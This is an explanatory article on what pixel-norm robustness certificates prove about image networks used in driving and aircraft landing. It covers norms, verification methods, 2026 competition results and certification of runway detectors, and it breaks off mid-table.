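# What pixel-norm robustness certificates establish about perception safety

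## Images as numbers, and the safety question

A pixel-norm robustness certificate is a mathematical proof about a neural network that takes images as input. It shows that, for one particular image, the network gives the same answer under any change to the pixels up to a fixed size. Researchers who work on these proofs often name safety as their purpose. For example, *FocusBranch* (2026), which presents a new proof method, lists autonomous driving, medical imaging and security screening as settings where such proofs could help. How much they can help depends on exactly what a proof covers and on what happens between the camera and the controls.

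### From camera to control

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples. Cars and aircraft use such networks to turn camera images into descriptions that other software can act on. The simplest task is classification, which gives a whole image one label, such as "stop sign" for a cropped picture of a sign. Detection draws a rectangle around each object and gives it a label and a confidence score. Segmentation gives every pixel a label, such as road, pavement or vehicle.

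A driving system runs several of these tasks at once. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page describes networks that detect objects, label pixels and estimate depth in each camera's raw images, and others that merge the video from all cameras into a top-down view of the road and the objects on it. Planning software uses that view to choose a path, and the controller turns the path into steering and braking.

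Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, adds lidar (laser ranging) and radar to its cameras. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the cameras read street signs and the colours of traffic lights, which the other sensors cannot do. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses the three kinds of sensor data into a set of objects and their attributes, and another that predicts how other road users will move and proposes a trajectory. A separate layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. A wrong label from a camera network therefore has to pass through several steps before it can cause a collision, and some of those steps may correct it.

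In aviation, the best-studied use is vision-based landing, in which a system estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway from onboard camera images. It does not need the ground equipment of the instrument landing system or rely directly on satellite navigation, as *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) points out. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) report flight tests of one such system in Florida, with two flights and eighteen approaches.

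In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), Theau and Ducoffe, who work at Airbus, describe a typical chain for estimating an aircraft's position from an image of the runway. A detection network proposes rectangles that may contain the runway, each with a confidence score and the image positions of the four runway corners. The software keeps the proposal with the highest score. A geometric solver then uses the surveyed coordinates of the real corners to compute where the aircraft must be for them to appear at those image positions. The solver can magnify small errors in the corner positions. On 1,000 images, the median position error was about 70 metres when the solver was given the true corner positions and about 201 metres when it was given the network's.

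*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Software shrinks each camera image to a grey grid of 8 by 16 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. A network uses these 128 numbers to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. The flight management system calculates a correction from the outputs of three such networks, each with its own camera, and the autopilot applies it. Paul and colleagues class a failure of the whole system as catastrophic, the most severe category in aviation.

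### Measuring a change to an image

Every digital image is a list of numbers. Most cameras deliver each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides it by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels is a list of 6,220,800 numbers. One step on the 0-to-255 scale is called a grey level, and it equals 1/255, or about 0.004, on the 0-to-1 scale. A change written as 8/255 is 8 grey levels, roughly 3% of the way from black to white.

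To compare two images, researchers subtract one list from the other and reduce the differences to a single number, a norm. Take an image of four grey pixels with the values 100, 200, 60 and 31, and a second image with the values 108, 200, 56 and 32. The differences are +8, 0, −4 and +1 grey levels. The three norms in common use give this change three different sizes:

| Norm | Rule | Size of the change |
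|---|---|---|
| L∞ | The largest change to any pixel value | 8 grey levels (about 0.031) |
| L2 | The square root of the summed squared changes | √(64 + 0 + 16 + 1) = 9 grey levels (about 0.035) |
| L0 | The number of pixels that change | 3 pixels |

L∞ and L2 are both Lp norms, which are computed by raising the size of each difference to the power p, adding up the results and taking the p-th root. As p grows, the largest difference dominates the sum, and in the limit, L∞, only that difference counts. L0 is not a true norm, because doubling every difference would double a true norm but leaves the count of changed pixels unchanged.

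The pixel ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all images within distance ε of it. In L∞ the ball is a box. With a radius of 8 grey levels, the first pixel of the example may take any value from 92 to 108, the second any value from 192 to 208, and so on, each independently of the rest. An L2 ball is round, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. In an L0 ball, a few pixels may change by any amount while the others stay fixed.

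These sets can be too large for any test programme to try every image. Each pixel in the L∞ example has 17 possible whole-number values, so the ball around the four-pixel image contains 17⁴, or 83,521, images. For the 128-pixel runway image, stored in the same way and with no pixel close to pure black or white, the count is 17¹²⁸, a number with 158 digits.

Radii in different norms cannot be compared by their numerical values alone. Shifting every value in the full colour frame by one grey level is a change of 1 grey level in L∞ and about 2,494 in L2. An L2 radius of 0.5, or 127.5 grey levels, allows a single value to move halfway from black to white, or all values to move by about a twentieth of a grey level each.

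### Adversarial examples and the choice of the ball

Interest in such small changes dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a well-trained image classifier give a wrong answer by making slight, deliberate changes to a picture. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recall in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, in some image collections, the human eye could not tell the altered pictures from the originals. Researchers have since built adversarial examples for many of the networks that a car depends on. Yan and Yin's (2025) survey, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, covers attacks on sign recognition, vehicle detection and lane segmentation, among others.

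Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why tiny pixel changes can alter a network's answer. Suppose a network's score for some class is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε × m × n. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They argued that real networks, though not plain weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same attack to work. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, by shifting each pixel by one grey level.

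The same paper contains an early argument for the L∞ ball. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than one grey level, so a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than that. This argument supports only a tiny radius. To justify larger radii, researchers appeal to human perception. Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, on scans of handwritten digits, reasoning that each pixel there means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the digits easily.

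Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) generalized the appeal to perception in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their framework begins with a set of allowed changes, which should capture the images a person would take for the same picture. They adopted the L∞ ball as a natural choice and left better measures of similarity to future work.

Researchers also used norms because they are convenient. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) says it uses a norm because what a person can see is hard to define rigorously, though it concedes that norms measure perceived similarity poorly. Researchers can ask people directly, but *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that this makes the search for adversarial examples very slow and yields no formula that an optimiser can follow. An L∞ ball, by contrast, is defined by a lower and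 an upper limit for each pixel, and a proof can start from those limits.

### Local robustness and certificates

Write F(x) for the answer that a classifier F gives on an image x. The classifier is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

for all x′ with ||x′ − x|| ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) uses this standard definition. A classifier scores each class and returns the one with the highest score, so local robustness means that the class returned for the original image scores higher than every other class throughout the ball.

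The definition of local robustness includes neither the true label nor the scene in front of the camera. A network is locally robust at a photograph of a stop sign even if it labels every image in the ball "speed limit 80". A useless network that returned "no pedestrian" for every possible image would be locally robust everywhere, at any radius. Some researchers also require the label to be correct. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) require every image in the ball to receive the true label of the original. The two definitions are equivalent on images that the network classifies correctly. But even in the stricter definition, the true label is one that a person gave to the original photograph, and the definition simply applies it to the rest of the ball.

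A certificate is a proof of local robustness at one image and one radius. A verifier is a program that searches for this proof. It ends by proving the property, finding a counterexample (an image in the ball with a different answer), or stopping without a result. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a network that is not robust at that image. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. When an incomplete verifier fails to certify an image, the network may still be robust there. Some methods replace the proof with a statistical guarantee that has a small, known chance of being wrong. Mangal and colleagues give 99.9% as the usual minimum confidence.

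Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, and the scoring of the field's annual contest reflects that. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong result. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verifiers' proofs assume exact real arithmetic, whereas the computers that run the networks round at every step. When two scores are almost equal, rounding can decide which class wins, so the outcome can differ between implementations of the same network.

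Researchers summarise many certificates by reporting certified accuracy, which is the share of test images on which the network is both correct and certified at a stated radius. Suppose a network names 95 of 100 photographed signs correctly, and a verifier certifies 60 of the 100, including 2 that the network misnames. The certified accuracy is 58%. The proofs for the 2 misnamed signs are valid, but they establish that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball around each image.

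### Proof compared with surviving an attack

Attacking a network is a less computationally demanding way to examine it. An attack is a program that searches the ball for an adversarial example, usually by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. Finding an adversarial example proves that the network is not robust within the ball, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is, because a different or longer search might succeed.

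Mądry and colleagues searched unusually hard for errors, restarting their attack from 100,000 random points in the ball for each of five images. The worst errors it found were all much alike. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the attack was close to the best that any method of its kind could do, but acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist. One of their networks, trained to resist attack, kept 46% accuracy under this attack on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. That figure is an upper bound on the network's worst-case accuracy, because a better attack could lower it.

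In tests of landing systems, Theau and Ducoffe varied the camera's roll angle and the image contrast instead of individual pixels, and searched for the settings that caused the largest errors in the computed position. The standard step-by-step attack often did worse than picking settings at random, so an engineer who relied on it would have overestimated the system's robustness.

Attacks give an upper limit on the true figure and certificates give a lower one, as Li and colleagues observe. If attacks on the 100 signs fool the network on 20 of the 95 it named correctly, the share on which it is both correct and robust is at most 75%, and the certificates show that this share is at least 58%. Only a proof can provide the lower limit, which holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

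Researchers disagree about how much that lower limit is worth to a car or an aircraft. Critics, including Theau and Ducoffe, argue that the errors that endanger vehicles come from changes in lighting and viewpoint, occlusion and unfamiliar objects, which proofs about small pixel changes do not cover. Defenders such as Mangal and colleagues reply that a network whose answer can flip under a change nobody would notice fails a minimal requirement for safe use, and that certificates are the way to bound that sensitivity around the images on which engineers have checked it.

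## How certificates are computed and how large the certified radii are

A certificate's value depends partly on how large a change it covers, which the proof method limits. The methods below all use the margin, which is the score of the class the network returned minus the score of a rival class. Local robustness means that the margin against every rival stays above zero throughout the ball, so a verifier computes a lower bound on each margin and checks whether it is positive.

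### Interval bounds

A network small enough to check by hand shows how this works. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which could be the values of two pixels, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

ReLU, a standard component of image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The network outputs "sign" when the margin h2 − h1 is positive and "no sign" when it is negative. For the input (0.6, 0.4), h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 0.5, so the margin is 0.3 and the output is "sign". The verifier must check whether the output stays "sign" for every change of up to 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, in each input.

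Interval bound propagation replaces every number with a range and carries the ranges through the network:

1. The inputs become x1 in [0.5, 0.7] and x2 in [0.3, 0.5].
2. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so h1 is in [0, 0.4].
3. The sum x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so h2 is in [0.3, 0.7].
4. The margin h2 − h1 lies between 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and 0.7 − 0 = 0.7.

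The final range includes negative numbers, so the method fails to certify the input. But the network can't reach the range's lower limit, because h1 is 0.4 only when x1 = 0.7 and h2 is 0.3 only when x1 = 0.5. Step 4 combines the two ranges as if the units varied independently, although both depend on x1. In this example, intervals certify radii only up to 0.075, and in a deep network the bounds become looser with each layer.

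Intervals are still useful because they take little more computation than running the network twice, which makes them practical during training. In certified training, the software calculates worst-case bounds for each training image and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds, so that the finished network is easier to certify. This usually makes the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

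### Linear bounds and branching

A more precise verifier carries formulas through the network instead of ranges. Within the box of radius 0.1, neither ReLU ever receives a negative number, so both pass their inputs on unchanged. The margin is then

(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2 − 0.5.

The x1 terms cancel. Since x2 is in [0.3, 0.5], the margin is in [0.1, 0.5]. The margin is always positive, so the input is certified. The network, input and radius are unchanged, so the earlier failure came from loose interval bounds, not a fragile network.

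The algebra gets harder when a ReLU can receive both positive and negative numbers within the ball. At radius 0.14, x1 − x2 runs from −0.08 to 0.48, and the graph of h1 has a bend at zero. Linear relaxation encloses the bent graph between straight lines. The line that joins its two endpoints lies on or above it everywhere, which gives

h1 ≤ (6/7)·(x1 − x2 + 0.08).

With this line in place of h1, the lowest possible margin in the box comes out at −0.02, and the certificate fails narrowly.

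Branch and bound rescues the proof by splitting the box at the bend and treating each part separately:

- Where x1 ≥ x2, the margin is 2·x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.02.
- Where x1 < x2, h1 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.22.

Both limits are positive, so the network is robust at radius 0.14. At radius 0.15 the margin reaches zero at the input (0.6, 0.25), so no sound verifier can certify a larger radius. A verifier that keeps splitting until no ReLU is undecided is complete, but it may have too many cases to check. Twenty undecided ReLUs can produce more than a million combinations, and an image network may have many thousands of undecided ReLUs.

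The leading verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The α stands for adjustable slopes. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU graph, and the program tunes these slopes to raise the lower bound on the margin. The β stands for multipliers that build each split's condition, such as x1 ≥ x2, into the bounds. The program runs on graphics processors so it can work on many cases at once.

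### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Engineers can also design a network to limit how quickly its output can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. If the function is the margin by which the predicted class outscores a rival class, a margin of m cannot reach zero until the input has moved by at least m/K. With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest value of m/K across all rival classes, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt*, which applies the method to very large networks.

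The constants of successive layers multiply. In the two-input example, the first layer stretches every L2 distance by √2, ReLU never increases a distance, and the final subtraction multiplies distances by at most √2. K is therefore 2, and the certified L2 radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15. This is exactly the distance to (0.6, 0.25), the nearest input with a margin of zero. The corners of the earlier box of radius 0.1 are about 0.14 from its centre, so the bound certifies the whole box too.

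The example is unusually favourable. In an ordinary network, the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, so the product of the layers' constants greatly overstates how much the whole network can stretch distances. This makes the certified radii tiny. Hu and colleagues avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing any distance. Their other components, such as sideways shifts and absolute values, do not increase distances either, so the complete network has a constant of 1.

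These certificates are deterministic and take almost no extra computation, because the radius follows from the scores that the network already computes. Software in a vehicle could calculate one for every camera frame as it arrives, which is impossible with a method that may need minutes per image. However, these certificates require severe restrictions on what the network can learn, which reduce its accuracy.

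### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. This whole procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. Let p be the probability that the original network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and suppose that p is above one half. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within an L2 radius of

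R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33.

The proof works because, if an attacker moves the image a short distance, the distribution of noisy copies around the new image largely overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot shift much. A move of distance d can reduce p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a move of 0.5 leaves the winning answer with at least about 91% of the vote, and a majority is guaranteed until the distance reaches R ≈ 1.16.

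A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If a change of 1.16, the full radius, is spread evenly over them, each one moves by about 0.003, or three quarters of a grey level. The same change concentrated in a single pixel is too small to turn it from black to white, because changing all three colour values from 0 to 1 takes a distance of √3, or about 1.73.

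The guarantee is probabilistic, because software can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. If all 100,000 copies in a sample receive the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then about 1.9, which is the largest that any image can receive at that sample size and noise level.

The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so it does not apply if the vehicle runs the original network once per frame to save time. To keep the guarantee, the vehicle has to run the vote on every frame. At 30 frames a second and 1,000 copies per frame, that means 30,000 runs of the network every second. Using fewer copies would mean smaller radii or lower confidence.

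Heavy noise also makes images hard to classify. Researchers can train the network on noisy images or first clean each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), a good denoiser brings the copies close enough to clean images for an existing classifier to handle them. The denoiser then becomes part of the certified system and adds to its running time.

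### What verifiers proved in the 2026 competition

The annual verification competition is the best public comparison of verifiers for networks that were not built with a Lipschitz limit. Its organisers run every verifier on rented computers of equal cost. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each case, and these may total at most six hours per benchmark. The best verifier on each benchmark receives 100 points, and the others receive a proportional share. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. Besides image classification, the benchmarks cover areas such as aircraft collision avoidance and power grids, and they include a small object detector and several image generators.

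α,β-CROWN won both tracks in 2026, having also won the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. On the regular track it scored 2,344 points and settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came close behind with 2,278.6 points. The share of settled cases is not a success rate for networks in general. Proposers chose the cases to fit the time limits, and for some benchmarks they removed those that were too easy.

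One benchmark uses VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 cases range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, fifteen in less than half a minute each and three in 17 to 19 minutes each. Branch-and-bound verifiers can therefore run on a network of that size, but the description in Ladner and colleagues gives no radii, so these results don't show how large a change the verifiers can handle there. Eighteen selected cases also can't provide a certified accuracy for the network.

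The benchmark closest to driving had a very different outcome. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan supplied three binary networks that recognise German traffic signs. Their weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. The networks read images 64, 48 and 30 pixels square, and classify 96.45%, 95.28% and 81.54% of ordinary test images correctly, respectively. For each network, Eraşcu and Postovan picked three test images at random and set L∞ radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. These radii are presumably on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a radius of 1 would include every image. Each of the resulting 45 cases had a time limit of 480 seconds.

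| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 44 |

No verifier proved a single case. α,β-CROWN found 34 of its 36 counterexamples in less than six seconds each. Eight of the nine unsolved cases come first in a group of five, where the radius is probably 1. If the groups do correspond to images, changing each value by at most 5 grey levels can alter the network's answer on all nine images. The sample is tiny, and the benchmark's description mentions no training for robustness, so the result is weak evidence about sign recognition in general. It does show that a network can be right on 96% of ordinary test images and still have no certificate at any radius tested.

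Certified training improves the picture considerably, at least for small images. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six classifiers with a method based partly on intervals and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report these results for four of them:

| Images | Network | L∞ radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
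|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | Standard | 2 grey levels | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide | 2 grey levels | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 8 grey levels | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet (64 × 64 pixels) | Wide | 1 grey level | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

To certify a radius of 8 grey levels instead of 2, Kaulen accepted a network that misclassifies over 40% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and has certificates for only about a third of all the images.

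Of the two networks trained for 2 grey levels, the wide one has the lower certified accuracy but may be the more robust. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of its images, so the share on which it is both correct and robust could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. Progress in certified accuracy now depends on faster verifiers as well as better networks. Recent work on this kind of training still uses small images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, tests its method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

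### Errors in the verifiers

The competition also showed that a verifier's verdict can't always be trusted. On the regular track, the organisers recorded 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN, and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. Agate, a new entrant, had 955, and its author traced the invalid counterexamples to a late bug.

The organisers detect a false proof when another program produces a valid counterexample or when the correct answer is known in advance. Other false proofs can go unnoticed. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, often in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed most images with adversarial examples and warned that it might therefore fail to expose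 unsound verifiers. ACT's results earned full marks because no counterexample contradicted them, but they could reflect either a better method or undetected errors.

In practice, a certificate is usually the output of a complicated program, so its reliability depends on that program having no relevant bugs. Ladner and colleagues name verifiers that output proofs as a long-term goal. A much simpler program could then check each step of the proof, and engineers would not have to trust the verifier itself.

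### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

For photographs of ordinary size, the largest certified radii come from limiting the network's Lipschitz constant and from adding random noise to its inputs. The usual test is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals, and nearly all results on it use L2 radii.

The best deterministic results come from Hu and colleagues, whose largest network has two billion parameters. They trained one version for a radius of 36/255 (36 grey levels) and another for a radius of 1. The first classifies 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 41.2%. The second classifies 41.0% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison. Size accounts for part of the gain. When they made the network four times as wide on a subset of 400 classes, certified accuracy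 at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off.

Methods that use random noise reach larger radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents HyCAS, which has a certified accuracy of 32.7% at radius 1.5, 2.1 percentage points above the best earlier method in its comparison. Its reported accuracy on unaltered images is 72.3%. With stronger noise, its certified accuracy at radius 2 rises from 5.42% to 24.8%.

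| System | L2 radius | Same change spread evenly over 224 × 224 × 3 values | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 36/255 | 0.09 grey levels | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 0.66 grey levels | 22.4% |
| HyCAS | 1.5 | 0.99 grey levels | 32.7% |
| HyCAS | 2 | 1.31 grey levels | 24.8% |

The third column also gives the radius of the largest L∞ ball that fits inside the L2 ball. Therefore, only the last row covers every image that differs from the original by up to one grey level in each value, and the certified accuracy in that row is about a quarter.

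Smoothing with diffusion models remains highly competitive, but it is slow. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents an approach that certifies ImageNet images 9 to 12 times as quickly as the leading diffusion-based methods. The approach outperforms the other methods in the paper's comparison, except those that use diffusion models, so a system that has to answer many times a second would have to give up some certified accuracy for speed.

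The same L2 radius allows a larger change per value on a smaller image, because the change is spread over fewer values. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, Hu and colleagues reach a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 108/255. A change of that size, spread evenly, shifts each value by nearly 2 grey levels. Certified radii for small benchmark images are therefore weak evidence about radii for camera images, which contain far more values.

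### The network in the proof and the network in the vehicle

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they don't cover the rounding errors of the network in a vehicle. Those errors vary between chips and software libraries, which may add the same numbers in a different order. Engineers also often convert a trained network to 8-bit integers to make it faster. The converted network computes a different function, so a proof about the original does not apply to it.

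The competition changed its rules because of this problem. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it broke the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. One verifier could therefore prove that no counterexample existed inside the ball while another presented one just outside it, and both contradictory answers would count as correct.

In 2026 the input of a counterexample had to lie inside the ball, with no tolerance. The organisers ran each submitted input through the network with a fixed version of standard software and checked the scores. If the scores violated the required property without any tolerance, the counterexample was valid and counted against any verifier that had claimed a proof. If they violated it only with a tolerance of up to 0.0001, the verifier that submitted it still received its points, but the counterexample did not count against other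 verifiers' proofs. Ladner and colleagues concede that the new rule makes verdicts reproducible but does not settle such borderline cases for other software.

At a radius of 0.14996, the two-input network's margin never falls below 0.00008, so the certificate is valid in exact arithmetic. But an error of 0.0001 in the margin could change the network's answer. Engineers can guard against this by calculating the largest rounding error the deployed network could make and certifying only images on which the margin stays above that error.

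The verifier also rounds numbers. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, so rounding could in principle push a bound that should be slightly negative above zero. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, is designed to keep its bounds valid despite rounding, but its developers' 2026 description claims this only for CPUs, not for faster GPUs.

A second gap arises because software crops and shrinks the camera frame before it reaches the network. A certificate for an ImageNet classifier covers changes to the 150,528 numbers that enter the network, not to the millions in the full frame. If the software shrinks the frame by plain averaging, a change of at most one grey level per pixel remains at most one grey level afterwards, so an L∞ certificate carries over to the frame. Other common methods give some neighbouring pixels negative weights, which sharpens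 the image slightly but can also enlarge changes. One widely used version of bicubic interpolation can turn a change of one grey level in the frame into nearly 1.6 grey levels in the shrunken image.

Verifiers can handle fixed resizing because each resized pixel is a weighted sum of the original pixels, so they can treat resizing as an extra first layer. Cropping is harder when another network decides where to crop. If a small change to the frame moves a detector's box by one pixel, the sign classifier receives a shifted picture, and many pixel values near edges change by dozens of grey levels. The shifted picture may lie far outside the certified ball, so a proof that covers this case has to include the detector as well as the classifier.

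## What is certified when a network draws boxes or labels every pixel

A classifier gives one label per image, so a verifier only has to prove that the label stays the same. Driving and landing systems also rely on detectors and segmentation networks, whose outputs are long lists of numbers. To prove anything about such a network, researchers must first decide which changes in those numbers count as a different answer.

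### From candidate boxes to a list of objects

A typical detector produces a fixed number of candidate boxes, often hundreds or thousands, and most of them contain nothing. For each candidate, the network outputs four coordinates, a confidence that the box contains an object, and a score for each class. Software then discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so the software also applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the most confident box left.

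A robustness definition for detectors has to tolerate small shifts in box coordinates and rule out large ones. Coordinates are continuous, and almost any change to the image moves them slightly, but a shift of a tenth of a pixel does no harm. If "the same answer" meant exactly the same list, hardly any detector could pass.

The software that processes the network's output can also turn a small shift into a large error. Suppose the network draws a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high around each of two pedestrians, with one box 14 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share a strip 26 pixels wide and together cover a width of 54, so the shared area is 48% of the total. If the software deletes one of two boxes when this share reaches 50%, it keeps both. If one box moves a single pixel towards the other, the share rises to 27/53, or 51%, and the software deletes one pedestrian's box.

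### Worst-case overlap with the true box

The area that two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together, is their intersection over union, or IoU. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA used it to define stability for a runway detector. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) require the detector's most confident box to keep an IoU of at least t with the true box throughout the perturbation set Ω:

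for all x′ in Ω, IoU(box(x′), true box) ≥ t.

Unlike local robustness, this property depends on the true box, so a detector that marks the same wrong place in every image fails it. The definition assumes that the true box doesn't move when the image is perturbed, which is reasonable for noise or a change in brightness but not for a moving camera.

The proof has two stages. A verifier bounds each of the four coordinates over the perturbation set, using methods such as linear relaxation. Software then calculates the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have. Take a true box of 100 by 20 pixels, and suppose that the verifier can only show that each predicted side lies within 3 pixels of its true position:

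| Predicted box | Size | Shared area | Area covered together | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sides move inward | 94 × 14 | 1,316 | 2,000 | 0.66 |
| Top and bottom move inward, left and right outward | 106 × 14 | 1,400 | 2,084 | 0.67 |
| The whole box moves 3 pixels right and 3 up | 100 × 20 | 1,649 | 2,351 | 0.70 |
| All four sides move outward | 106 × 26 | 2,000 | 2,756 | 0.73 |

The lowest possible IoU is 0.66, so the software can certify this box at t = 0.5 but not at t = 0.7. To find this minimum, it only has to check the 16 boxes that have each side at one end of its range. This is because, as long as the boxes overlap, moving a side towards its true position raises the IoU, wherever the other three sides are.

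A cruder method applies interval arithmetic to each operation in the IoU formula. It combines the smallest shared area, 1,316, with the largest predicted area, 2,756, and gets 1,316 / (2,000 + 2,756 − 1,316), or 0.38. That is too low to certify the box even at t = 0.5. No single box can have both areas, because every side would have to move inward for the first and outward for the second.

Small objects are harder to certify. If the true box is only 20 by 4 pixels, an uncertainty of 3 pixels in each edge lets the top and bottom edges meet. The predicted box could then have no area, so the lower bound on the IoU is zero.

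### The runway study

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on 40 synthetic images of clear-weather approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport, at distances of 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles (0.6 to 2 kilometres) from the runway. They shrank the images to 256 by 256 pixels. At that size, the true box around the runway covers 70 to 706 pixels, at most about 1% of the image.

The network is small, and Cohen and colleagues call it a toy model. It has three layers of image filters followed by two layers of 128 units, and it outputs only the four coordinates of a single box. It therefore doesn't need to rank candidate boxes or suppress duplicates, but it outputs a runway box for every image, even if there is no runway.

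They set t at 0.5 and first tested noise, with an L∞ ball around each image as the perturbation set. In the table, CROWN is a linear-relaxation method, and CROWN-IBP is a faster method that combines linear and interval bounds.

| Bounds on the coordinates | Bound on the IoU | Radius 0.0004 | Radius 0.0006 | Radius 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | Exact | 97.2% | 75.0% | 27.8% |
| CROWN | Interval arithmetic | 25.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
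| CROWN-IBP | Exact | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |

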